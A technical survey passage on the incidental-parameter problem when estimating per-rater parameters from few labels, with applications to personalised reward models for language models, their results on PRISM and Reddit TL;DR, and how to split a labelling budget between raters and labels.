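When raters differ in strictness, a natural remedy is to give each rater a strictness parameter and fit these parameters together with the shared model. A person's ideal point and a rater's error rates are also private parameters. Each new rater adds parameters, but each parameter is still estimated from one person's few labels. Errors in these estimates can bias the shared estimate, and recruiting more raters does not remove the bias. Statisticians call this the incidental-parameter problem.

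### The Neyman–Scott example

Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott described the problem in 1948. In their example, rater t gives n scores

yₜᵢ = μₜ + eₜᵢ

where μₜ can be any number and the noise eₜᵢ is normal, with the same variance σ² for everyone. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the data most probable. Here it estimates μₜ by the rater's average score, and σ² by the average squared distance between the scores and these averages.

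Those distances are too small, because each average comes from the same scores it is compared with. A score's squared distance from the true μₜ is σ² on average. But the rater's average itself misses μₜ by a squared error of σ²/n, and the fit treats this part of the noise as if it belonged to μₜ. The expected estimate is therefore

σ² − σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n

If a model fits a separate mean for each rater, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance they share is too low. On average, it is half the true variance with two scores per rater and 90% with ten, whether there are a hundred raters or a million.

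This also distorts estimates of how much raters disagree. In the earlier example with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, averages of two scores have a variance of 1 + 4/2 = 3 across raters. Correcting for noise with the estimated σ² of 2 gives 3 − 2/2 = 2, twice the true disagreement.

The difference between a rater's two scores has variance 2σ² whatever μₜ is, so half the average squared difference estimates σ² correctly, given enough raters. *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) nevertheless attributes the failure to the model rather than the method, because σ² measures variation around means that two scores cannot determine.

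In linear regression, estimating a separate intercept for each source does not harm the slope estimates, because subtracting each source's averages removes the intercepts. Subtraction does not remove them when the labels are yes-or-no.

### The doubled slope

Suppose raters approve or reject answers, and rater t's log-odds of approving an answer are aₜ + bx, where aₜ is the rater's leniency and x is 1 if the answer cites its sources and 0 if it doesn't. Each rater labels one answer of each kind.

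If a rater gives both answers the same label, maximum likelihood makes aₜ infinite, which predicts both labels perfectly for any b, so the rater has no influence on the estimate of b. If the labels differ, the best value is aₜ = −b/2. Each label then has probability F(b/2) if the rater approved only the answer with sources, and F(−b/2) if the rater approved only the other, where F is the logistic curve. The fit is best when F(b/2) equals the share of these raters who approved the answer with sources. If the true value of b is b₀, the true share is F(b₀), so the estimate converges to 2b₀.

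For b = 1, citing sources multiplies the odds of approval by 2.7, but the learner would estimate a factor of 7.4. The same thing happens with pairwise votes if the learner fits a parameter for each voter's habit of picking the left-hand answer.

Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, credits this result to Andersen and Hsiao. Abrevaya (1997) showed in *The equivalence of two estimators of the fixed-effects logit model* that, with two labels per person, halving the estimate gives exactly the same estimate as the conditional method described below. Because every slope doubles, a ranking based on the slopes stays the same, but the model overstates how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

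Greene also simulated data with more labels per person. Each simulation had 1,000 people and two slopes, both with a true value of 1. The table gives the average estimates over 200 simulations.

| Labels per person | First slope | Second slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.06 |

Increasing the number of people from 100 to 1,000 did not reduce the bias. Greene still considered it substantial at 20 labels per person, whereas *Bias in Conditional and Unconditional Fixed Effects Logit Estimation* reports negligible bias with 16 or more.

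Adding raters can make the problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias, so the estimate concentrates around a wrong value. With T raters supplying n labels each, the bias is of order 1/n, while the standard error falls as 1/√(nT). According to *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach to the Incidental Parameter Problem in Likelihood Models* (2024), the bias is negligible beside the standard error only if T is small compared with n, which is not the case when many raters each supply few labels.

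### Conditioning on a person's total

Georg Rasch found a way to remove the intercepts from the logistic model around 1960, and Erling Andersen later worked out its statistical properties. The learner considers only which of a person's answers were approvals, taking their number as given. With two labels x₁ and x₂, the chance of approving only the second is e^(aₜ + bx₂)/D and the chance of approving only the first is e^(aₜ + bx₁)/D, where D is the same in both. Given exactly one approval, the chance that it went to the second answer is therefore

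e^(aₜ + bx₂) / (e^(aₜ + bx₁) + e^(aₜ + bx₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x₂ − x₁)))

The factor e^(aₜ) cancels. The table shows this for two raters with b = 1, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

| | Strict rater (aₜ = −2) | Moderate rater (aₜ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves the first answer | 11.9% | 50.0% |
| Approves the second answer | 26.9% | 73.1% |
| Approves only the second | 23.7% | 36.6% |
| Approves only the first | 8.7% | 13.4% |
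| Share of single approvals that go to the second | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The last row is the same for both raters, so the learner can combine data from raters of any strictness. However, the method discards raters who give both answers the same label, which happens 68% of the time for the strict rater and half the time for the moderate one. It also does not estimate anyone's leniency, so it cannot predict whether a particular rater will approve an answer.

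The formula above is the Bradley–Terry model, with bx as an answer's utility in log-odds. When one person rates two answers differently, the two ratings therefore act as a vote between those answers. *Random pairing MLE for estimation of item parameters in Rasch model* (Yang and Ma, 2024) uses this to estimate a separate quality for every item. The method divides each person's ratings into random pairs, keeps the pairs with different ratings and fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry model to them. Each rating belongs to only one pair, so the resulting comparisons are independent.

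With T people and an average of r ratings per item, the largest error in any item's estimated quality is of order √(ln T / r), ignoring factors for how widely people and items vary. No method can do better than order 1/√r. The first bound requires an average of at least two ratings per person, and r must exceed a multiple of ln³T (ln³T is about 2,600 for a million people).

This method cannot use a rating from a person who gives only one. A learner who assigns items at random can still use such ratings by averaging over people, as with ideal points.

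Fitting each person's strictness jointly with the item qualities gives inconsistent estimates if the number of items is fixed. But *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) proves that this joint fit becomes accurate if the numbers of ratings per person and per item both grow, even slowly.

### Modelling the distribution of the parameters

Conditioning makes no assumption about how strictness varies across people. A random-effects model instead treats the private parameters as draws from a distribution, which the learner estimates. In the Neyman–Scott example, suppose the μₜ are normally distributed with mean μ and variance τ². The best estimate of a rater's mean is then

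wȳₜ + (1 − w)μ, where w = nτ²/(nτ² + σ²)

and ȳₜ is the rater's own average. The formula pulls, or shrinks, each average toward the population mean, and it pulls harder when the rater has given few scores. Using it with μ, τ² and σ² estimated from the data is called empirical Bayes. For example, with τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and two scores, w is 1/3. A rater who averages 8 in a population with mean 5 gets an estimate of 6.

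The next table compares the expected squared errors for the same variances.

| Scores per rater (n) | Weight on own average (w) | Error of own average | Error of population mean | Error of shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With two scores, treating everyone as average is more accurate than using each rater's own average, and shrinkage is better than either.

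The simplest random-effects models also assume that the private parameters are unrelated to the inputs. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose their own prompts, programmers might be stricter than other visitors. A model that ignored this would treat part of their strictness as a sign of worse answers about code. *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (Chamberlain, 1980) suggests letting the distribution of the private parameters depend on the inputs, but the learner must then specify the form of that dependence.

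Greene's simulations show how much damage the wrong assumption can do. They used the probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve, and private parameters correlated with the inputs. The true value of both slopes was again 1.

| Method | Estimated slopes, 3 labels per person | Estimated slopes, 8 labels per person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore differences between people | 0.95 and 0.66 | 0.80 and 0.60 |
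| Random effects unrelated to inputs | 0.42 and 2.63 | 0.25 and 2.29 |
| Separate parameter for each person | 1.87 and 1.77 | 1.33 and 1.24 |

With three labels per person, Greene prefers ignoring the differences between people to fitting a parameter for each person. With eight, it is unclear which is better. The random-effects model did worst in both cases, although a version that allowed for the correlation might have done much better.

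### Correcting the bias

A learner can also keep the separate parameters and subtract an estimate of the bias. If the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, halving the number of labels per person doubles it. The learner can fit the model once to all the labels and once to half of each person's, then subtract the second estimate from twice the first. With Greene's averages for the first slope at ten and five labels, this gives 2 × 1.16 − 1.38 = 0.94, which is much closer to 1 than 1.16.

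This correction needs enough labels for the approximation to hold. It is impossible with two labels per person, because each half of the data would have only one label per person, which gives no information about the slope when the intercepts are free. Other corrections change the equations that maximum likelihood solves, so that small errors in the private parameters hardly affect the shared ones. *A Neyman-Orthogonalization Approach* points out that the simplest such correction still leaves bias from the noise in the private estimates.

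When each item also has its own parameter, few labels per item cause the same problem as few labels per person. *Individual and Time Effects in Nonlinear Panel Models with Large N, T* (2013) covers the analogous case of parameters for people and time periods, and develops corrections for data with many of both.

### When two labels do not determine the slope

All these remedies assume that the data contain enough information to determine the shared part. Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, proves that this can fail with two yes-or-no labels per person. In his model, the curve that turns aₜ + bx into a probability is known, but leniency may have any distribution and may depend on the inputs. If the inputs have a limited range and the curve is not logistic, some slopes cannot be identified, however many people are sampled.

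Conditioning works for the logistic curve because the chance of approving only the second answer is e^b times the chance of approving only the first, however strict the rater is. Under the probit model with b = 1, this ratio is 5.3 for a rater who approves the first answer half the time and 8.4 for a rater who approves it 2% of the time. The ratio in the population then depends on the mix of strict and lenient raters, so a different slope with a different mix can produce the same labels. Chamberlain shows that only the logistic curve keeps the ratio constant.

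For other curves, inputs with an unlimited range can make the slope identifiable. Even then, the error cannot fall as fast as the usual rate of 1/√T, so halving it takes more than four times as many people.

*Fixed-effects binary choice models with three or more periods* (Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Mugnier, 2023) finds a family of curves, including the logistic, for which three labels per person are enough to identify the slope. The logistic curve is usually chosen for convenience, and real raters may not follow it. When a learner has two labels per person, the precision of its slope estimate may therefore come from the assumed curve.

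### Ranking items with unknown thresholds

Ranking items can take many ratings when raters' strictness is unknown, even if the raters agree on which items are better and never make errors. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser, 2025) studies J items with scores between 0 and 1. Each rater has a private threshold in the same range and approves exactly the items that score above it. Raters arrive one at a time, and the learner chooses which items each of them rates.

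A user's labels can reveal the order of two items only if the user's threshold lies between the items' scores. If the scores are a distance g apart and thresholds are uniform, finding such a user takes 1/g users on average. Two random scores are very close often enough that the average of 1/g is infinite, and so is the expected number of users needed for a perfect ranking. If the scores of J items were evenly spaced, the expected number would be about J ln J, or 460 users for 100 items.

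Villemaud and colleagues therefore measure how far a ranking could still be wrong. They take the two most different orders that fit all the ratings, and add up the differences in each item's rank. When T is much larger than J, the expected total is about

2DJ²/T

where D measures how poorly the thresholds match the scores. It is 1 when both have the same distribution. If thresholds are uniform but nearly all scores lie in the upper half of the range, D is about 2, because half the users have thresholds where there is almost nothing to separate.

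For 100 items and D = 1, the total is about 20 with 1,000 users and 2 with 10,000. Swapping two neighbouring items changes the total by 2, so a nearly perfect ranking requires on the order of J² users. The same lower bound applies to the number of ratings, because the learner has no information about a user's threshold before that user's first rating.

Villemaud and colleagues' algorithm keeps the items in ordered groups whose internal order is unknown. When a user arrives, it searches for the group that contains the user's threshold by having the user rate an item near the middle of the remaining range at each step. The user then rates every item in that group, which splits it into approved and rejected parts. The algorithm needs on the order of T ln J + J ln T ratings, which matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor. They sketch this result without proving it formally, and only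 for scores and thresholds with the same distribution. Their simulations agree with it.

In simulations with J items and J² users, the number of ratings was roughly 2J² ln J, or about 92,000 for 100 items. Sorting 100 items takes only about 660 error-free comparisons, because any user can compare any two items.

Much of this difference comes from the absence of noise. In the Rasch model, which includes noise, even a rater whose threshold lies outside the gap between two items sometimes approves only the better one. If a rater approves each of two similar answers about half the time, four ratings yield one usable comparison on average. The advantage of comparisons is then a constant factor, though a large one for very strict or lenient raters. Villemaud and colleagues expect noise and disagreement to make ranking harder in absolute terms, which is consistent with this calculation because comparisons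 of close items become noisy too.

They also note that the algorithm may perform poorly when users are noisy or disagree. A scale with more levels would reduce the number of users required. A five-point scale, for example, gives each user four thresholds and cuts that number to about a quarter.

### Learned embeddings for raters

Some models learn an embedding for each rater, a list of numbers that describes the rater's tastes, and use it with the features of the answers to make predictions. The incidental-parameter problem applies to these numbers too. A rater with ten of them and only three votes also has fewer labels than the minimum described earlier.

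Developers commonly add a penalty that keeps embeddings small, which acts like a normal distribution centred on zero. The Neyman–Scott example suggests that this reduces the bias without removing it. If a learner shrinks each rater's average by the ideal weight w, the average squared distance between the scores and the shrunk estimates is

σ²(n − w)/n

For two scores with τ² = 1 and σ² = 4, this is 3.33, compared with 2 without shrinkage and a true value of 4. The missing 0.67 equals the expected squared error of the shrunk estimate in the table above. A full random-effects model adds it back by averaging over plausible values of μₜ instead of using only the best one. By analogy, a model that averages over plausible embeddings for each rater should be less overconfident than one that stores a single embedding per rater.

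Sorting raters into a few types is another option. Hahn and Moon (2010), in *Panel Data Models with Finite Number of Multiple Equilibria*, observe that the bias may be less severe if private parameters take only a few values, because the chance of assigning someone to the wrong type falls very quickly as n grows. Suppose one type approves 80% of answers and the other 20%. A majority of three labels assigns a rater to the wrong type 10.4% of the time, and a majority of eleven does so 1.2% of the time. Sorting by two or three labels would still misclassify many raters, especially if the types were more alike.

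A learner can also limit the complexity of the whole collection of preferences. *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Fan, Kwon and Zhu, 2025) assumes that each user's utility depends smoothly on a few hidden features of the items. The table of all users' utilities then has approximately low rank, meaning that a few patterns explain most of it. The method penalises complexity in the table of choice probabilities, then corrects the bias that the penalty introduces. Because it pools information across users through the hidden features, it needs far fewer comparisons per user than estimating each ranking separately. The guarantees assume a fixed set of items and randomly chosen comparisons, so they do not extend directly to a neural network whose raters write their own prompts.

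## What models trained on real raters show

How much these limits affect AI models depends on how many judgments each real rater gives, how many shared features are needed to describe the differences between raters, and how rare the rarest tastes are. Existing datasets and trained models give good evidence about the number of judgments, some about the number of features, and very little about rare tastes.

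### Judgments per rater

A learner can tell that two judgments came from the same rater only if the dataset records who made them. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) consider this a small requirement in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, since an anonymous ID for each rater is enough. Developers still usually ignore such IDs and fit one reward model to all raters' judgments, so each answer gets a single score.

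The table compares three datasets that link judgments to raters. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on 21 language models in 8,011 conversations. In Reddit TL;DR, paid workers compared pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The figures for both come from *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which included only the TL;DR workers with at least 50 judgments.

| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per rater | Link between judgments and raters |
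|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena log to August 2024 | 491,867 identifiers | 3.7 votes | Identifiers derived from network addresses |
| PRISM | 1,500 participants | 5.3 conversations | Participant identifiers |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 workers | about 4,000 comparisons | Worker identifiers |

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) put the PRISM average at 5.7 conversations per participant, presumably because they leave out participants who held none (*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*).

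These datasets have either many raters who each gave a handful of judgments or a few raters who each gave thousands. The TL;DR workers each gave enough judgments for a learner to fit them separately, but the 40 of them cannot represent a large population.

### How a low-rank reward model works

A low-rank reward model applies the idea of a shared representation to raters. LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, uses almost exactly the linear model described at the beginning. An existing reward model first turns a prompt and an answer into a list of 4,096 numbers, e. A k × 4,096 matrix B then turns this list into k scores, s = Be, one for each of k shared reward functions. Rater t's utility for the answer is a weighted sum of the scores:

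u = θₜ₁s₁ + θₜ₂s₂ + … + θₜₖsₖ

Suppose one function scores brevity and another politeness. Answer A scores 2 for brevity and 0 for politeness, and answer B scores 0 and 1. A rater with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 values A more than B by 1.6 − 0.2 = 1.4, so the Bradley–Terry curve with β = 1 gives an 80% chance of choosing A. A rater with the opposite weights values A less than B by 0.4 and chooses it 40% of the time. In practice, the learned functions have no names, and it may be hard to say what each one scores.

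The learner fits B and all the θₜ together to maximize the probability of the observed votes. It averages the loss within each rater first, so that people who vote often do not dominate. When a new person arrives, the learner keeps B fixed and fits only that person's k weights, which is an ordinary logistic regression. Bose and colleagues chose k from values between 2 and 50 by cross-validation, picking the value that best predicted held-back judgments.

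LoRe also requires each rater's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1, which leaves k − 1 free numbers per rater. Because weights can't be negative, LoRe needs a separate function that rewards bluntness to represent a rater who dislikes politeness.

Two older methods describe raters differently. PAL gives each rater an ideal point, as in the models of Coombs and his successors, but makes that point a weighted mix of a few shared prototypes. This reduces the unknowns specific to each rater from one per feature to one per prototype. VPL trains a network to summarise a person's comparisons in 512 numbers, from which another network computes the person's utilities.

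### Accuracy on real raters

Bose and colleagues compared these methods with a single pooled model. From PRISM, they kept 1,286 people with at least six dialogues each. Half were training raters, with an average of 3.84 labels each, and half were new raters, with an average of 3.87 labels each for fitting their weights. For TL;DR, they used 20 training raters with 100 or 150 labels each and 20 new raters with 50 each. The table gives the percentage of held-out comparisons that each method predicted correctly. Standard deviations over 20 random splits were 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

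| Method | PRISM, training raters | PRISM, new raters | TL;DR, new raters (100 labels per training rater) | TL;DR, new raters (150 labels per training rater) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One pooled model | 64.0 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

LoRe's 10-point gain on new PRISM raters is surprising because fewer than four votes cannot determine many weights. The training raters supplied only about 2,500 labels, while B and the θₜ have about 47,000 entries for k = 10. The method depends heavily on the existing reward model, whose 4,096 numbers already contain much of what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

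A few votes can be enough if most people fall into a few common types. If there are two types, and people choose the answer in their type's preferred style 80% of the time, four votes assign a person to the right type about 90% of the time. Some of the gain could also come from better shared functions rather than individual weights. Giving every new rater the same average weights would separate these effects. But LoRe's accuracy on new raters rose steadily as Bose and colleagues gave it more labels from each rater, so the individual weights must contribute something.

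The PRISM counts are also hard to reconcile. Bose and colleagues report an average of seven dialogues for each of the 1,286 people, which makes about 9,000, but the whole dataset has only 8,011 conversations. They may have counted parts of a conversation separately. If parts of the same conversation were in both the training and the test data, prediction would be easier than for a new conversation.

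LoRe's gains on TL;DR are smaller. With 100 labels per training rater, it beat the pooled model by 6.2 points on new raters. With 150, its lead fell to 2.4 points because the extra labels improved the pooled model by 4.3 points and LoRe by only 0.5. So some of the apparent benefit of personalisation may have come from the pooled model having too little data.

In several of these tests, PAL and VPL gained little over the pooled model or did worse. On new PRISM raters, they scored 2 to 3 points below it, although PAL nearly matched LoRe on the training raters. Each has about 2.4 million shared parameters, which is probably far too many for 2,500 labels. Bose and colleagues ran both methods with the methods' original settings, so better tuning might help.

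### How much personalisation can gain

The possible gain from predicting separately for each person depends on how much people disagree. Let p be a person's chance of choosing A over B. A pooled model must make the same prediction for everyone, so its accuracy is at most the larger of E[p] and 1 − E[p]. Barreto and colleagues point out that a model that predicts separately for each person can reach the average, over people, of the larger of p and 1 − p. In the 85/15 population, that raises the accuracy from 53.2% to 67.6%.

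Learning each rater's tastes does not improve predictions where all raters agree. The statistical survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example from PRISM in which a person asked who the South African president was. One model answered Jacob Zuma and the other Cyril Ramaphosa, and the person preferred the second answer, which was correct. Knowing this person's tastes would hardly help to predict that choice.

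People's inconsistency also limits accuracy. In the small study of repeated comparisons, participants made the same choice after three days 68% of the time. If the repeated answers were independent, the best possible predictor of their choices would be right between 68% and 80% of the time, depending on how much the strength of their preferences varied. LoRe's 71% on PRISM would be close to this limit if its raters were equally inconsistent.

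### Asking a new user chosen questions

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, use the same weighted sum but choose which comparisons to show a new user. After each choice the user makes, their method looks for the combination of reward functions whose weight for that user is most uncertain. It then generates two responses that differ in that combination. If earlier choices have shown how much the user cares about brevity, the next pair might differ in humour instead.

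According to Shenfeld and colleagues, 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a user's weights. In tests with simulated users, five were enough to beat a standard reward model. Real users preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time. This result does not isolate the benefit of personalisation, because answers optimised for a pooled reward model might also have beaten the defaults.

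Shenfeld and colleagues also found that training was unstable when it started from random values. One reason is that many choices of B and the θₜ make identical predictions. For example, doubling all the reward functions and halving all the weights leaves the predictions unchanged, as does replacing two functions with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. The votes can identify only the subspace that the functions span. Shenfeld and colleagues instead start from a matrix factorisation of the raw votes and add a penalty that keeps the weights small.

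### Allowing for uncertainty about raters

Lee and colleagues object that LoRe and similar methods treat weights estimated from a few votes as if they were exact. They instead represent each rater by a normal distribution. Their method combines estimates from each of the rater's comparisons, giving more weight to the more certain estimates, so the distribution narrows as comparisons accumulate. It then compares the rater's distribution with k shared ones and gives the largest weights to the closest.

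During training, the method also moves predictions toward 50% when the reward functions that matter to a rater disagree. It divides μ, the weighted average of the differences in score between two answers, by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the weighted variance of those differences. Suppose a rater weights two functions equally, and answer A scores 3 points higher than answer B on one and 1 point lower on the other. Then μ = 1 and v = 4, and the predicted chance of choosing A falls from 73% to 65%. The correction depends on how evenly the weights are spread, so it also applies to a rater who has mixed tastes and thousands of labels.

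Lee and colleagues tested their method on PRISM, TL;DR and simulated raters. They report that it predicted the choices of both training raters and new raters better than LoRe, PAL, VPL, Shenfeld's method and a pooled model did.

Another option is to give raters no private parameters. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) fits one scoring rule for everyone and multiplies differences in score by a factor that depends on facts about the rater, such as age. A large factor means the rater consistently picks the better answer, zero means the rater is guessing, and a negative factor means the rater tends to pick the worse one. The number of unknowns does not grow with T, so the model can use a single vote from each rater. But it treats two people with the same recorded characteristics as identical, and it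 cannot represent people who value different things.

### Simulated raters

Results with simulated raters are clearer but less informative about people. PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts, each with answers from eight language models, and ten reward models have scored every answer. Bose and colleagues created 1,000 training raters and 1,000 new ones by mixing these ten scores in different proportions.

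| Simulated population | Pooled model, new raters | LoRe, new raters |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters follow one reward model | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Intermediate | 87.2% | 93.6% |
| Most uniform mixtures | 93.1% | 96.1% |

The gain shrank as the raters became more alike. All the accuracies are much higher than those for real people, partly because the simulated raters never make errors and compare only their best and worst answers to each prompt. Each training rater also supplied 45 labels, about twelve times as many as in PRISM.

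Barreto and colleagues simulated raters who like or dislike each of 13 features of a text, such as its length or its share of adverbs. Their reward-feature model was not given these features and had to learn its own functions, usually 32. Sixty raters labelled the training data, and the researchers measured accuracy on 500 new raters. A pooled model was right 62.6% of the time.

| Labels from each new rater | Accuracy of the reward-feature model |
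|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five labels or fewer, the personalised model did worse than the pooled one. Shrinking each new rater's weights toward the average would probably have closed most of this gap. Real people are less consistent than these raters, so they might need to supply more labels before personalisation helps.

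This experiment used few labels only for the new raters. Training ran for 6,000 steps with 32 labels per step, or about 3,200 labels from each of the 60 training raters. The experiment therefore does not show whether a learner can find the shared functions from many people with three votes each.

Several alternatives did poorly. Two 2024 language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given ten of a rater's earlier choices in the prompt. Refitting only the last layer of the pooled model to each new rater gave 62.9%, almost the same as no personalisation. Barreto and colleagues conclude that training without rater identities fails to capture the features on which people differ. However, the last layer has 1,024 weights, too many to estimate from ten labels even if the features are right.

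A test closer to real preferences used eight or ten existing reward models as the raters and predicted the choices of each from the others. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. The test excluded comparisons on which two or fewer of the reward models disagreed with the majority, so the gain would be smaller if all comparisons were included.

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes using low-rank models to keep AI systems up to date as values change. The learner finds the reward functions once, then fits only new weights for each new generation of raters. Freedman simulated raters with values from different centuries and allowed negative weights, which LoRe forbids, so that raters could oppose what others favour. In the largest group, the average weight on equality rises from −1.0 in the 16th century to +1.2 in the 21st. The fixed reward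 functions can represent this reversal because equality already influenced the early raters' judgments, even if negatively. They could not represent a value that had no influence on any early rater's judgments.

### The number of dimensions and rare tastes

Simulated raters cannot show how many dimensions real preferences have, because researchers choose that number, such as 10 in PersonalLLM and 13 in Barreto and colleagues' experiments. LoRe's results on PRISM and TL;DR suggest that a few dozen functions or fewer can improve predictions for real people, but they do not show that people differ in only that many ways. The weights of 20 TL;DR raters can span at most 20 dimensions, and cross-validation will exclude a real but rare dimension if the data are too sparse to estimate it.

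Average accuracy also reveals little about how well a model predicts rare tastes. If 1% of the PRISM training raters shared an unusual taste, they would be about six people with 25 labels in total, far too few to find one direction among 4,096 features. If accuracy for this group fell from 60% to 50%, the overall average would fall by only 0.1 points, a tenth of the standard deviation between splits. Measuring the loss would require identifying these people and testing on them separately, which takes many labels from each.

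### A bound in raters and labels per rater

Barreto and colleagues also prove how closely the average loss in the training data matches the average loss over the whole population. The loss measures how badly a model predicts a judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a model chosen before seeing the data, the difference between the two averages is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

(1/(3T)) × [g + √(g² + 18gT(τ² + σ²/n))], where g = ln(2/δ)

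Here τ² is the variance between raters in their average loss, and σ² is the average variance of the loss within a rater. The expression τ² + σ²/n also appears in the formula for a mean, because the bound is on an estimate of mean loss. The bound falls roughly as 1/√T as the number of raters T grows with n fixed, but if T is fixed, it never reaches zero, however many labels n each rater supplies.

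Take δ = 0.05, τ² = 0.01, σ² = 0.04 and a total of 10,000 labels.

| Labels per rater (n) | Raters (T) | Largest difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.27 |

Barreto and colleagues conclude that the best use of a fixed number of labels is to collect one per rater, although they note that this may not be feasible. This does not contradict the results on minimum numbers of labels, because their bound compares training loss with true loss. It does not show whether a learner can find a model with low loss from one label per rater.

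When the learner chooses a model after seeing the data, the bound also depends on the capacity R of the class of models, much as in Baxter's theory, and g becomes ln(2R/δ). If every rater has k free weights, ln R grows in proportion to the number of raters, so adding raters no longer shrinks the bound.

Barreto and colleagues avoid this by treating the step that fits a rater's weights as part of the model. To predict one judgment, the model first fits the weights to other judgments from the same rater. If it uses ten judgments for fitting, a rater who counts as n = 1 in the bound supplies eleven labels.

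### The best number of labels for a given budget

The recommendation of one label per rater also assumes that a new rater costs nothing to recruit. Suppose that recruiting a rater costs R and each label costs L. With a budget C, a learner that collects n labels per rater can afford T = C/(R + nL) raters. Putting this into the variance of an estimated mean, (τ² + σ²/n)/T, gives

(1/C) × (τ²R + σ²L + nτ²L + σ²R/n)

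Only the last two terms depend on n. One grows with n and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the rule stated at the beginning:

n = (σ/τ) × √(R/L)

For example, suppose recruiting a rater costs $8 and each label costs $0.50, with τ² = 1, σ² = 4 and a budget of $10,000. The best number of labels per rater is 2 × √16 = 8.

| Labels per rater (n) | Raters (T) | Total labels | Standard error |
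|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,176 | 1,176 | 0.065 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 833 | 6,667 | 0.042 |
| 16 | 625 | 10,000 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 172 | 17,241 | 0.078 |

The number of labels per person need not be exact, since collecting half or twice the best number raises the standard error by only about 5%. But collecting just one label from each person raises it by more than 50%, because most of the money then goes on recruitment. The same formula approximately minimises the bound of Barreto and colleagues if the variances of the scores are replaced with those of the loss.

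For votes on one pair of answers, τ² is the variance of p and σ² is the average of p(1 − p). In the 85/15 population they are 0.047 and 0.202, so σ/τ is about 2.1. At the prices above, about eight votes per person is again best for estimating how often A wins. Estimating average utility takes more votes per person, but Aiyer and Shao note that even a platform with many voters may struggle to get repeated comparisons from any one of them.

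It is better to collect more labels per rater when learning a shared representation than when estimating a mean. For well-spread sources, the total number of labels needed grows by a factor of about k/n once n falls below k, so collecting fewer than k labels per rater requires more labels in total as well as more raters. In the earlier example with d = 1,000, k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the costs at the same prices would be as follows.

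| Labels per rater (n) | Raters (T) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 million | $22.5 million |
| 10 | 100,000 | $1.3 million |
| 100 | 10,000 | $580,000 |

At these prices, the cost keeps falling as n rises, until there are too few raters to cover all k directions. A small sample of raters is more likely to miss the rare tastes in a real population, so the table understates the value of recruiting more people.

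### Testing the trade-off with a fixed total

A direct test would hold the total number of labels fixed and vary how many people supply them. Barreto and colleagues varied the number of simulated raters from 20 to 100 and found that accuracy on new raters improved. But they lengthened training in proportion, so each rater supplied about the same number of labels and the total grew about fivefold. Bose and colleagues kept the number of raters fixed on TL;DR and raised the labels per rater from 100 to 150. Because the total grew in both experiments, neither shows whether additional labels should come from the same people or from new ones.

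The Arena log may be large enough for such a test. If the most active 1% of voters in the whole log cast at least 50 votes each, as they did in the part that Chen and colleagues studied most closely, the log would contain nearly 5,000 voter identifiers with that many votes. A researcher could train one model on four random votes from each of 4,900 of them and another on 50 votes from each of 392. Each model would train on 19,600 votes, and both could be tested on voters left out of both samples. Drawing both samples from these active voters would keep differences between frequent and occasional voters from affecting the comparison.
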